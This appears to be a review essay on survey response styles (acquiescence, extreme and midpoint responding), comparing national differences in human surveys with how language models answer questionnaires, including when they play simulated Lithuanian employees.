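- Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, reports an exploratory result in which simulated groups carried some information about who scores higher, although the levels were wrong.

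Some of the evidence is unfavourable. *Population Fidelity* (2026) scored simulated populations on several components, and the pattern of group differences had the lowest score in 69 of 72 cases.

All these studies test imitation, where a researcher can subtract one simulated group's answers from another's. When a prompt names no country, there is no second group to subtract. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that the models' answers to such prompts were close to the answers they gave for the United States. But when the study ranked 90 real populations by closeness to the no-country answers, the United States came anywhere from 4th to 24th, depending on the model.

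### Stable habits behind unstable answers

A model can have a stable response style even if its opinions are unstable. Suppose a model answers 5, 2, 4 and 1 to four questions on a five-point scale. A researcher reverses the labels, and the model gives the same numbers again, which now stand for 1, 4, 2 and 5 on the original scale. Its opinions are reversed, with a correlation of −1 between the two sets. But both times, half the answers are at an endpoint and none is at the midpoint, so its indices of extreme and midpoint responding stay the same.

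Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. With four options and no neutral one, it favoured some countries over others. When it was also given a neutral option, it chose "no preference" every time, so the ranking of countries disappeared. This needn't be midpoint responding, because "no preference" is also the sincere answer of anyone who thinks that all lives count equally. Distinguishing the two would require questions on unrelated subjects.

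Models can also share a response habit but err in opposite directions. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, three models predicted people's views on vaccine safety and almost never chose the neutral option, which a quarter of real respondents had chosen. On average, GPT-5.4-mini's predictions were too favourable to vaccines and Claude Sonnet 4.6's were too unfavourable.

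A stable style can produce a stable ranking of nations even from random opinions. In the earlier four-question example, the model's answers had a spread of 0.5 around the midpoint, country M's a spread of 0.4 and country E's a spread of 1.6. Suppose the model keeps its spread and its average, but its opinions change at random from run to run. Its squared distance from M can range from 0.01, if its pattern matches M's perfectly, to 0.81, if its pattern is the exact opposite. Its squared distance from E can range from 1.21 to 4.41, so M is closer in every run. A researcher who repeated the study and found the same nearest country each time might take this as proof that the model has stable values, even though only the spread of its answers around the midpoint was stable.

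## How much nations differ in response style

Psychologists have measured national response styles for decades and generally find that nations differ. They disagree about whether the differences are large enough to affect which nation a language model appears to resemble. They also disagree about whether the differences are consistent, so that a nation that avoids the endpoints of the scale in one survey also avoids them in the next.

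### Students in four countries

*Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) reports a reassuring result from 5,162 eleventh-grade students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. The students answered 57 questions about school, ability and parents' expectations, all on seven-point scales. The table gives the average number of times a student chose the midpoint or an endpoint.

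| | Japan | Taiwan | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint answers (of 57) | 17.0 | 15.0 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Endpoint answers (of 57) | 13.0 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 15.0 |

Japanese students chose the midpoint almost 50% more often than American students did. Canadians used the endpoints about as rarely as the Japanese and Taiwanese, so endpoint use did not separate East Asian from North American students in the same way. These differences are small compared with those between students in the same country. The published test statistics imply that nationality accounts for about 10% of the variation in midpoint use and only 2% in endpoint use.

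Chen and colleagues then tested whether style had produced the national differences in answers. They merged the seven options into three (disagree, middle, agree), which removes any effect of choosing endpoints, and then dropped the middle answers. The national differences should have shrunk if style had caused them, but they hardly changed. Nationality explained an average of 20% of the variation in answers on the original scale, 22% with three options and 20% with two. American and Japanese students differed significantly on 47 questions both before and after these changes.

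The comparison between Canada and the United States was less robust. Merging response options reduced the number of questions with significant differences from 27 to 16. The information lost in merging may explain part of this drop, but a drop is also what one would expect if response style matters most between countries with similar opinions. Such countries usually occupy the top of a language model's ranking. The test also does not correct for acquiescence.

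### The share of variation between nations

Van Dijk, Datema and colleagues (2009), in *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys*, covered more countries and also measured acquiescence. They used International Social Survey Programme answers on five topics from 16 countries. To measure acquiescence, they subtracted the share of disagreeing answers from the share of agreeing ones, separately for positively and negatively worded statements, and averaged the two results. Country explained about 12% of the variation in acquiescence and 11% of the variation in extreme responding.

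The figures behind those averages vary widely by topic. Country explained 4% of the variation in acquiescence on questions about the role of government and 23% on questions about the family. For extreme responding, the figure ranged from 3% on religion to 20% on social inequality. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that nations differ more in style on topics that people find personal, but there is little evidence for this. A group of 41 Dutch respondents rated social inequality and the family as the most personal topics, yet country explained only 6% of the variation in acquiescence on social inequality. The survey's designers also did not set out to balance their statements, so real disagreement between nations about the family could account for some of the 23%.

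The broadest of these studies, *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* (Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, 2016), covered 7,122 adults in 55 cultural groups from 33 nations. The participants rated 19 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree), with ten worded in one direction and nine in the other. They also responded to Schwartz's 21 portraits of people, which the European Social Survey also uses. The paper reports that differences between groups accounted for 25% to 28% of the variation in response style, depending on the style and the type of question.

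The group averages listed in the same paper imply a much lower figure. For endpoint answers to the 19 statements, the variance is about 2.25 for the group averages and about 18.5 for individual scores, so roughly 12% of the variation is between groups. The same calculation gives 11% for acquiescence on the statements and 14% for endpoint answers to the portraits. These figures fit the other studies better, so about a tenth is a more believable estimate than a quarter.

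| Study | Groups compared | Acquiescence | Extreme responding | Midpoint responding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 4 countries | | 2% | 10% |
| Van Dijk and colleagues | 16 countries | 12% | 11% | |
| Smith and colleagues, as reported (statements) | 55 groups | 25% | 26% | |
| Smith and colleagues, from their group averages (statements) | 55 groups | 11% | 12% | |

A tenth of the variation in response style is too small a share to be much help in guessing a person's nationality from how they fill in a form. It matters more when researchers compare a model with national averages, because averaging over a thousand people largely cancels out the other nine tenths but leaves the national part.

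### Where the styles are found

Studies that compare many countries find some regional patterns. Anne-Wil Harzing, who studied 26 countries in 2006, describes them in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2022). People in northern and western Europe agreed less readily than people in southern Europe and most of Latin America. Japan had the lowest acquiescence and the highest midpoint use of the 26 countries. Russians and Poles disagreed often and seldom chose the middle, whereas Bulgarians and Lithuanians did the opposite. Chinese Malaysians generally fell between Malays and people in China and Hong Kong, so one country can contain more than one style.

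Smith and colleagues found an even larger contrast within Peru, where rural participants chose an endpoint on an average of 6.93 of the 19 statements and urban participants on only 1.72. That gap is wider than the one between Swedes (3.78) and Lebanese Muslims (7.96). The two Peruvian samples had only 68 and 76 people, recruited through acquaintances and community groups, so neither figure is a good estimate for the population. Even so, a gap this large is a reason for caution about phrases like "the Peruvian response style".

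Pourdavood's ranking puts Germany, New Zealand, Britain and Sweden among the nations closest to Claude Sonnet 4, a model that chose many endpoints. In the data of Smith and colleagues, people in those four countries chose endpoints on about a fifth of the 19 statements, while Egyptians and Lebanese did so on about two fifths. A shared habit of choosing endpoints should therefore have made Claude's answers closer to those of Egypt and Lebanon. Claude came out nearest to Germany, which is evidence against endpoint use as the explanation for its ranking.

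A model that stays near the middle of the scale would appear close to a country like Sweden partly because Swedes avoid the endpoints. People in Japan, Singapore and Thailand also avoid them, so scale use alone would bring the model near those countries as well. A researcher can't check this with a survey confined mostly to Europe.

### Two estimates of consistency

A response style can be called national only if it shows up in more than one survey. The two estimates already mentioned differ widely. Smith reported correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 in 2004, while Fischer and colleagues found an average of 0.096.

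A simple model makes the gap easier to understand. Suppose that a nation's average on any questionnaire is the sum of two unrelated parts, a general tendency to give high answers and something particular to that questionnaire. If the general tendency accounts for a share *s* of the variation between nations on every questionnaire, any two questionnaires will correlate at *s*. Under this model, Smith's figure implies that acquiescence produces half or more of the national differences in average answers, and Fischer's implies about a tenth.

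Smith's figure is probably too high. Smith and colleagues report that it came from seven surveys, each covering at least 34 nations and none containing reversed items. They took a nation's average rating across unrelated questions as its level of acquiescence. But if people in a nation really do consider many things important, their average will be high without any acquiescence, and it will be high again in other surveys that ask what they consider important. Six of the seven estimates agreed well. The exception came from questions about how other people in the respondent's society behave, as one might expect if the other six partly measured respondents' own enthusiasm.

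Fischer and colleagues found signs of this problem. A nation's average rating of all the values in an earlier questionnaire of Schwartz's is one of the usual indicators of acquiescence. This average correlated at 0.70 with how obliged employees feel to stay with their employer and at 0.43 with how strongly they identify with the employer. Both correlations could reflect a habit of agreeing, but the researchers think that high ratings partly express real motivation. They recommend averaging over many unrelated topics, so that the content cancels out.

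Their own method has the opposite weakness, because it would push the correlation between scales down. They collected published national averages on anxiety, health, self-esteem, goals at school, commitment to an employer, fairness at work and leadership, and added four existing indicators of acquiescence. Some of these scales contain reversed items. Half of the ten statements in Rosenberg's self-esteem scale, for example, are worded negatively, which largely removes acquiescence from the published score. Real differences between nations could also work against a positive correlation, since an anxious population presumably has lower self-esteem. The averages also came from separate studies of students, patients' control groups and employees, which adds noise.

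The number of subjects that go into each estimate matters too. If single questionnaires correlate at *r*, the averages of two sets of *k* questionnaires correlate at

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With *r* at 0.096 and *k* at 14, R is 0.60. Consistency can therefore be weak between single questionnaires and still be strong between very broad averages. Smith's surveys were broad, though hardly as broad as 14 unrelated questionnaires. The lower figure, 0.096, is more relevant to comparisons with language models, because those comparisons usually rest on a single survey.

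Balanced items also support the lower figure. Fischer and colleagues included one index of acquiescence from a balanced set of personality items, and its average correlation with the other measures was only 0.081. In the 2016 data of Smith and colleagues, a group's acquiescence on the 19 statements correlated at 0.11 with its acquiescence on the 21 portraits. With 55 groups, the 95% interval for that correlation is about −0.16 to 0.36, which includes zero but not values near 0.5.

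The small tendency that remains varies systematically between countries. Fischer and colleagues averaged their indicators for 41 countries and found that high answers were more common in poorer countries (a correlation of −0.39 with gross domestic product) and less democratic ones (between −0.42 and −0.63, depending on the index). They were also more common in countries where data quality was rated as poor in an earlier personality study (−0.50). That last result suggests that part of national acquiescence comes from some respondents who struggled with the questionnaire or took little care over it.

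### Disagreement over what predicts style

If national styles follow from deeper features of a culture, different studies should find the same predictors. Most studies have looked at the dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede derived from a survey of IBM employees, such as individualism, power distance and uncertainty avoidance (a preference for rules and discomfort with ambiguity). *The relation between culture and response styles* (Johnson, Kulesa and colleagues, 2005) analysed about 18,000 questionnaires from employees in 19 nations. The table compares its results for acquiescence with those of Harzing and Van Dijk.

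| National characteristic | Johnson and colleagues | Harzing, 26 countries | Van Dijk and colleagues (median correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Less acquiescence | Less acquiescence | −0.55 |
| Power distance | Less acquiescence | More acquiescence | 0.25 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Less acquiescence | More acquiescence | 0.37 |

The studies agree about individualism but contradict one another on the other characteristics, including power distance. Johnson and colleagues found less acquiescence in nations with higher power distance, although people who defer to authority ought to be more likely to agree with the statements in an official questionnaire. However, Smith and colleagues point out that only ten of the 19 nations in that study had data on acquiescence. Ten nations are too few to separate the effects of correlated characteristics, and power distance and individualism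 correlate at −0.67 in Hofstede's data.

Studies also disagree about which cultural dimensions are related to extreme responding. Johnson and colleagues link it to power distance and to masculinity, Hofstede's term for an emphasis on assertiveness and competition. Van Dijk and colleagues found almost no correlation with power distance (0.06) and a weak one with masculinity (0.25), but a strong one with uncertainty avoidance (0.64). In their data, wealth predicted less acquiescence (−0.48) but did not predict extreme responding (0.00). Researchers therefore cannot use a table of cultural dimensions to work out whether a model's response style would make it look more like a particular nation. They have to measure the nation's style, preferably in the same survey.

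### When the format changes

Even measuring nations in the same survey may not be enough to compare their response styles, because a nation's style can depend on how a question is asked. In *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, Diamantopoulos, Reynolds and Simintiras (2006) concluded from a quasi-experiment that national differences in style do not hold across question formats, and that these differences affect comparisons between countries inconsistently.

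Acquiescence was less stable than endpoint use across the two formats that Smith and colleagues used. A group's acquiescence on the statements barely predicted its acquiescence on the portraits, but its endpoint use correlated at 0.83 between the two. The table shows some of their groups.

| Group | Average, statements (1–6) | Average, portraits (1–6) | Endpoints, statements (of 19) | Endpoints, portraits (of 21) |
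|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 3.56 | 3.76 | 3.78 | 3.76 |
| Japan, mainland | 3.50 | 3.55 | 3.82 | 3.02 |
| Thailand | 3.51 | 4.40 | 2.58 | 4.27 |
| Uganda, Baganda | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.15 | 3.07 |
| China, east | 3.78 | 3.81 | 5.33 | 3.46 |
| Malaysia | 3.93 | 3.96 | 3.00 | 4.68 |
| Egypt | 3.57 | 4.23 | 7.29 | 7.81 |

The Baganda were among the readiest to agree with statements and among the least ready to say that a portrait was like them. Thais showed the opposite pattern. The personal characteristics behind acquiescence also differed between the two kinds of question. People who saw themselves as self-reliant agreed with fewer statements but said more of the portraits were like them. Differences in the questions' content may explain some of this. Whatever the cause, the European Social Survey contains both kinds of question, and a correction for acquiescence based on one kind could make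 answers to the other less accurate.

Endpoint use is steadier, but not perfectly steady. The eastern Chinese chose more endpoints than Malaysians did on the statements and fewer on the portraits. The same people also answered both sets of questions, so the 0.83 shows that the habit carries over between formats, not that a fresh sample would show it ten years later. The factual questions that He and van de Vijver studied give better evidence on whether the habit lasts. Nations' scores on the general style factor, which mainly contrasts extreme with midpoint responding, followed a pattern similar to the one in an earlier analysis of attitude questions.

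The number of answer options also affects response style. According to the textbook chapter *Instrument Bias*, Hui and Triandis (1989) found that Hispanics chose endpoints more often than European Americans on a five-point scale, but not significantly more often on a ten-point scale. Many World Values Survey questions use ten-point scales. In 2009, Harzing and many collaborators found that people chose endpoints and midpoints less often with seven options than with five, although differences between countries remained and acquiescence barely changed.

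### Translated labels and the language of the questionnaire

Some apparent national differences in response style may come from translation. Villar (2009), in *Agreement answer scale design for multilingual surveys*, noticed that the labels on agreement scales vary between language versions of the big international surveys. The option next to "strongly agree" is plain "agree" in some countries and closer to "somewhat agree" in others. A person who simply agrees may find "somewhat agree" too weak and choose "strongly agree" instead.

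Data from more than 40 countries in the International Social Survey Programme supported this. Adding a word such as "somewhat" was associated with more extreme responding but not with any difference in acquiescence. Villar had also expected it to reduce midpoint responding, but the data did not support that. Since Van Dijk and colleagues took their figures from the same survey programme, wording may have contributed to the differences in extreme responding that they attribute to countries. If a researcher gives a language model the English labels and compares its answers with those of people who saw stronger or weaker labels, the model and the people have answered different questions.

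The language of a survey also changes how people answer. Harzing (2006), in *Response styles in cross-national survey research*, found that people chose the middle more often when they answered in English and endpoints more often when they answered in their own language. Those who knew English well answered more as they would in their own language. Perhaps people choose the middle when they are unsure of the nuances of the English wording. If so, this part of midpoint responding has little to do with national values or manners, and it disappears as a person's English improves.

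The language of a questionnaire affects the content of answers as well as response style. For *Does Language Influence Response Styles?* (2004), Harzing and collaborators in 14 countries gave some students a questionnaire in English and others the same questionnaire in their own language. Harzing standardised each student's answers before comparing the two groups, which removed differences in average level and spread. On cultural values, students answering in their own language had differed from British students in 51 comparisons, and in 25 of these the English version produced significantly different answers from the native-language version. The same happened in only 5 of 21 comparisons on a neutral subject, students' reasons for choosing their courses. The language had changed which values students rated above others, so correcting for scale use would not remove this effect.

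### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

National averages also depend on whom people compare themselves with. A person who says she is "very religious" usually means compared with the people around her. Heine, Lehman and colleagues call this the reference-group effect in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (2002). Like response style, with which it is easily confused, it makes the same number mean different things in different countries. It isn't a response style, because it depends on what the question is about.

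Scholars of many kinds describe East Asians as more collectivist than North Americans, but Heine and colleagues noted that questionnaires don't show it. Of 76 published comparisons, 42 went in the expected direction and 34 in the other, which is no better than chance. The researchers then asked 14 academics who specialise in Japan, none of them psychologists, about the 23 items of a standard questionnaire. On every item, the majority opinion matched the usual description of the two cultures.

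To find out whether reference groups could explain this, they tested 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Each participant answered the ordinary questionnaire, then versions that asked for comparisons with "most Japanese" and with "most North Americans", in varying order. The expected cultural differences appeared more strongly when the questionnaire named a comparison group. This suggests that reference groups matter, but asking people to compare themselves with most Japanese also encourages them to use their stereotypes of the Japanese, and the 14 experts might share those stereotypes.

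The preprint *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* argues that the effect is not real. The International Social Survey Programme and the World Values Survey show a strong positive correlation between national wealth and how high people place themselves on a scale of social position. If people judged their position only against their compatriots, the average would be the same in rich and poor countries. The preprint concludes that respondents understand the scale in the same absolute way everywhere.

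This rules out a strong version of the effect, but a weaker one survives. Let a person's answer be θ − bm, where θ is the person's true level, m is the national average and b is the weight of the comparison with compatriots. Averaged over the nation, the answer is

m − bm = (1 − b)m

The preprint tests the case where b is 1 and national differences vanish from the survey. If b is 0.7, the survey shows only 30% of the true differences, but the nations are still in the right order and the correlation with wealth can still be very high. Heine and colleagues themselves say that comparison with others is just one of the ways people arrive at an answer. Wealth is also unusually visible across borders, while people may have a much vaguer idea of how religious or obedient foreigners are.

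A weak reference-group effect would make response style more of a problem for studies of language models, because it shrinks the differences in values between national averages but not the differences in scale use. Scale use then accounts for a larger share of the remaining differences. It is also unclear whose standards a model applies when it rates something as "very important", since it is trained on text by people from many countries and has no national population of its own to compare itself with.

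### Style beside differences in values

Among the students Chen and colleagues surveyed, nations differed less in response style than in opinion. Nationality explained about 20% of the variation in answers to a typical question, but only about 10% of the variation in midpoint use and 2% in endpoint use. The real gap is probably larger, because style was measured by a count over 57 questions, which is much more reliable than a single answer and should have made national differences in style easier to detect. However, the questions were about school and ability, and nations could differ more or less in their opinions on religion or sexuality.

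The 55 groups of Smith and colleagues give a rough measure of how much acquiescence varies. The group averages on their statements run from 3.42 to 4.03, a range of about 12% of the length of the scale. On the ten questions that Pourdavood lists as examples, the range of national averages is between 47% (women's equal rights) and 88% (homosexuality) of the scale. Those questions come from a set chosen because nations disagree about it, so they make opinion look especially important compared with acquiescence. Ordinary multiple-choice questions allow a fairer comparison. Khan and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.114 between countries on such questions, while the standard deviation in acquiescence between the 55 groups is about 0.03 on the same scale. Squaring the ratio of the two gives a variance ratio of 8%, close to the tenth that the correlations of Fischer and colleagues imply.

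A similar calculation for extreme responding can use the gap of 0.09 that Wightman and colleagues found between Sweden and Bulgaria. Smith and colleagues have no Bulgarian group, but neighbouring Romania may serve as a stand-in. Swedes chose endpoints on 20% of the statements, urban Romanians on 30% and rural Romanians on 34%. If a model always answers in the middle, the earlier arithmetic implies that a difference of this size would produce between a quarter and two fifths of the gap. The effect would be smaller for models that take sides, and smaller still if Bulgarians favour the midpoint, as Harzing's 26-country study found.

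Response style can still affect the order of nations whose opinions are similar. The most familiar example from personality research is conscientiousness, where self-ratings put countries in a puzzling order. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* found that differences in response style may explain part of that order. Germany and Libya differ far too much on whether homosexuality is justifiable for any measured national style to have created the gap. But Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand have nearly equal correlations with Claude, and their order could easily depend on how often each nation's respondents choose the ends of the scale.

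## Which response styles language models show

Researchers have tested language models for response styles using two kinds of prompt. The first asks survey questions without telling the model to answer as someone else. The second tells the model to answer as a particular respondent, such as a 22-year-old office worker in Lithuania. Claims about which nation a model resembles usually rest on the first kind of prompt, but the most detailed measurements of endpoint and midpoint use come from the second.

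### Agreeing with opposed statements

A model that agrees both that it is an extravert and that it is an introvert is probably not describing its personality. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found this pattern when they gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a 50-item personality test that more than a million people had taken online. Let F be a respondent's average answer to the ordinary items and R the average answer to the reversed ones, both on a scale of 1 to 5. Reversing the second average turns it into 6 − R, and the paper's "agree bias" is the gap that remains:

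a = F − (6 − R) = F + R − 6

People averaged close to 0 on a, while GPT-4 scored 0.6 and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. Because a is twice the distance between the average raw answer and the midpoint, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 leaned towards agreement by about three quarters of a point per answer on average. GPT-4 leaned by 0.3 points, a stronger lean than 89% of people showed, but not statistically unusual.

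Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, found that nine language models, all versions of Llama 2 or GPT-3.5, did not consistently share people's tendency to say yes to leading questions. They took 176 survey questions that offered a choice, such as whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the pandemic, and reworded each to begin with "Wouldn't you agree" or something similar. Models trained on human feedback were less affected by the leading wording than their versions without that training, but more affected by spelling mistakes.

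Both results come from models that are now several generations old. The two tests also measured different things. In one, models rated opposed statements, while the other compared a model's "yes" with its earlier choice between two options.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, repeated the first kind of test on a much larger scale. They gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire with nearly as many reversed items as ordinary ones, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Leaving out random error, they write an answer as

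x = m + k(θ − m) + b

Here m is the midpoint, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, k is 1 for ordinary items and −1 for reversed ones, and b is the bias towards agreeing or disagreeing. Because k changes sign and b does not, the averages for the two kinds of item should correlate negatively across respondents who differ mainly in personality, and positively across respondents who differ mainly in bias. For the five traits, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from 0.61 to 0.81 among models. The correlations among models stayed above 0.5 without the five models that gave the same number to every item.

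The paper also reports that bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. This is the same finding in another form, because if the two averages vary equally, the share due to bias is (1 + r)/2, and a correlation of 0.81 gives about 90%.

Bias can account for a large share of the variation between models without being large. Suppose the bias has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across models, while the trait has one of only 0.2 because developers train their models towards a similar pleasant personality. Bias then accounts for 86% of the variation. If the trait's standard deviation were also 0.5 points, the same bias would account for half.

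Some models were also biased towards agreement and others towards disagreement. The bias was slightly weaker in larger open models, but not significantly. The ten proprietary models were less biased, matching the median person on two of the five traits and showing about twice as much bias on another two. These models therefore share no tendency to agree that would make them all more similar to the nations where people agree most readily.

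### Denying an inner life

Some of this bias may come from the content of the statements rather than a response style. For a person, "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" describe opposite tendencies, but a model that denies having feelings could reject both. If it answers 1 each time, the formula gives a bias of −2, the strongest possible tendency to disagree, even though the model was responding to what the statements said.

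Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, offer evidence that models differ in this way. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, values, emotion and well-being, reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, and looked for dimensions that the scores shared. One component explained 47.1% of the variance between models in these scores, and the next explained 12.0%.

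To interpret the component, three raters who didn't know the hypothesis judged what several hundred items were about. Models that scored high on the component tended to give higher answers to items about inner life and lower answers to items describing socially desirable qualities. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the component reflects partly how readily a model claims to have experiences and partly how much it avoids socially desirable answers.

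On that reading, the component is not a response style, because it depends on what the question is about. A pure habit of agreeing would raise the answers to every item. But among the items most closely tied to the component, only some answers rise with it, such as those about feeling overwhelmed, while others, such as those about loneliness, fall.

Acquiescence may still contribute to the component. The raters' judgments explain only 22.1% of the variation in how items relate to it. Plisiecki and colleagues also rely on a second score, which gives more weight to items on which models disagree less when told to answer as a typical human. This score correlates with the component at 0.864, but all its weights are positive, so a model that gives high numbers to every item would also score high.

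A model's denial that it has an inner life should affect its answers less in most values surveys, because a model can answer whether abortion is justifiable without claiming to feel anything. The denial could affect answers to questions about happiness and to Schwartz's portraits, which have no reversed items that might reveal it.

### A bias towards "no"

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion to Sühr and colleagues. Braun gave each of five models, including GPT-4o, nearly 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts, in English, German and Polish. In a neutral version, for example, the models had to answer whether a contract clause was valid or void. In other versions, they could answer only yes or no to "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

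In English, replacing the neutral question with a plain yes/no question increased the answers equivalent to "void" by between 31% and 203%. GPT-4o, for instance, chose the second option 1,265 times when asked the neutral question, but answered "no", which also meant "void", 2,145 times when asked the yes/no question. Four of the five models said "no" even more often when asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then meant that the clause was valid. Braun concludes that models are biased towards the word "no" in English, whatever it means, and finds no clear pattern in German or Polish.

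The published counts do not support this conclusion well. When a model is asked whether it disagrees, "no" corresponds to the first option of the neutral question, but the study compares it with the second. GPT-4o answered "no" 1,476 times, more than the 1,265 times it chose the second option but far fewer than the 2,129 times it chose the first. When "no" is compared with the first option, all five models answered "no" less often than their neutral answers predict. The neutral question also always listed the same option first, so a preference for whichever option came first could have distorted the baseline.

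The "agree" and "disagree" questions are opposite wordings of the same question, so they can serve as balanced items without the neutral version. A consistent respondent says yes to one and no to the other, so half of the answers are yes. The table shows the actual share of yes answers, calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 48% | 64% |
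| Mistral Small 24B | 60% | 43% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 67% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 50% | 66% |

Four of the five models answered yes too often in English, while GPT-4o was almost exactly balanced. All five answered yes too often in Polish. By this calculation, the models seem to lean toward agreeing rather than disagreeing, though some of the extra yes answers could come from trouble with the awkward "do you disagree" wording.

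This removes much of the conflict with Sühr and colleagues. The rest probably comes from differences in task and model. Whether a clause is valid has a right answer, and a model's bias on questions about contracts may differ from its bias on questions about its own personality. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested newer models on logic problems and found that some strongly favoured yes and others no.

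### Models in the role of Lithuanian employees

The best figures on how often models choose endpoints and midpoints come from two papers by the same two researchers, who had models answer a workplace survey in the role of real employees. The survey has 68 items on work performance, engagement and attitudes to change, and 263 employees in Lithuania had answered it. Each model received the profiles of 100 of these employees, which included age, education and position, and answered in Lithuanian as each one.

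In *Plausible but Not Valid*, published in August 2026, 37 models chose endpoints an average of 22 percentage points less often than the employees did, and the midpoint 17 points more often. A simulated person's answers also varied less across the items, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for a real person's.

The October follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid*, corrects two mistakes in the first version of that work. The human data file stored the answers to 13 reversed items in reversed form, while the model answers were in their original form. The index labelled acquiescence was also the wrong one, because it subtracted the average answer to reversed items from the average answer to ordinary items. That difference is zero for someone who agrees with everything and high for someone who answers consistently. After both corrections, GPT-5.4-mini's acquiescence exceeded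 the employees' by 0.21 human standard deviations, down from 1.29.

These corrections don't change the endpoint and midpoint figures, because reversal only swaps the two endpoints and leaves the midpoint in place. In the follow-up, which covers 47 models that answer in text, the median model chose an endpoint for 3% of its answers and the midpoint for 38%, compared with 27% and 21% for the employees.

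For acquiescence, the median excess was 0.21 standard deviations. The earlier paper's average was 0.24, with a range from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. These averages are small because the acquiescence index largely cancels out two larger differences. Compared with the employees, the typical model agreed much less with ordinary statements and much more with reversed ones. Answers closer to the middle would produce both differences, because most of the ordinary statements on these scales favour change, as most employees did.

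The follow-up also tested 14 "decision models", a new kind of model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. Their acquiescence ranged from 0.27 standard deviations below the employees' to 3.54 above it. In many of them, most of the excess came from reversed items, which suggests that they misread negative statements. For example, Microsoft-Decision-1 averaged 3.86 on "I usually resist new ideas", while the employees averaged 1.86. GPT-6 Luna's excess was 0.53 when it answered in text and 1.48 as a decision model, but the prompts and settings also differed, so the output format may not be the only cause.

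### Is this any nation's style?

The shares from the workplace survey can be compared with those of the students Chen and colleagues studied. The students answered on seven-point scales, while the workplace survey used mostly five-point ones, so only large differences are informative.

| Respondents | Endpoints | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian employees | 27% | 21% |
| American students | 26% | 21% |
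| Japanese students | 23% | 30% |
| Median of 47 models playing Lithuanian employees | 3% | 38% |

The models differ from the employees in the same direction as Japanese students differ from American ones, but by much more. Even the urban Peruvians in the data of Smith and colleagues, who avoided endpoints unusually strongly, chose them for 9% of the statements. The typical model in this role therefore avoids endpoints more strongly than any national sample mentioned so far.

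Most models' acquiescence is within the ordinary human range. If about a tenth of the variation in acquiescence lies between nations, as the human studies suggest, the standard deviation between nations is about a third of that between people in one country. An excess of 0.21 is then about two thirds of a typical difference between a nation and the world average. Nova 2 Lite's 1.26 would be nearly four times that difference, more than one would expect of any nation.

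These results don't show that the same models are as moderate when they answer as themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 gave many endpoint answers to Pourdavood's moral questions, while some models in the European study by Wightman and colleagues stayed near the middle. In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026), ten models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics but took progressive positions on some, such as social tolerance. Such moderation can bring a model closer to moderate nations, but it is not a response style.

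### Where the moderate answers come from

One obvious explanation, training for neutrality on contested questions, can't account for the workplace survey results, because typical statements in that survey, such as "I can plan my work so that I finish it on time", aren't contested.

Training could also encourage moderate answers in general. *Probable but Not Valid* suggests this as a reason why newer models spread their answers less, but did not test it. The 11 newest models chose endpoints in 2% of their answers and the older ones in 4%, a difference that could be chance. A better test would compare the same model before and after training. Tjuatja and colleagues did this for reactions to wording, but not for endpoint or midpoint use.

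Training may also change how models describe themselves without changing how they behave. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had models rate their own habits, such as how cautious or wordy they are. These ratings correlated at only 0.09 on average with people's ratings of the models' replies. Models that rate themselves moderately may therefore be emphatic in conversation.

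For models playing a respondent, a simpler explanation is that a profile reveals very little about how a particular person will answer, and the safest guess about an unknown person is near the average. *Probable but Not Valid* shows this effect with a regression that predicts each answer from the profile, based on the answers of 163 other employees. When the researchers rounded the regression's expected answer to the nearest option, the match with the real distribution of answers was only 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as GPT-5.4-mini's 0.66. When they drew answers at random from its predicted probabilities, the match rose to 0.99. The rounded answers bunched together because each was a best guess, since the regression had no training in politeness or neutrality.

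The same thing happens when a researcher reduces a model's probabilities to a single answer. When asked how one employee would rate that statement about planning, a decision model called Jev 1.13 gave the options from 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.01, 0.15, 0.53, 0.30 and 0.01. The expected answer is 3.15, which rounds to 3, and the most probable answer is also 3. Either method records a midpoint, although the model gave the other four options a combined probability of 0.47.

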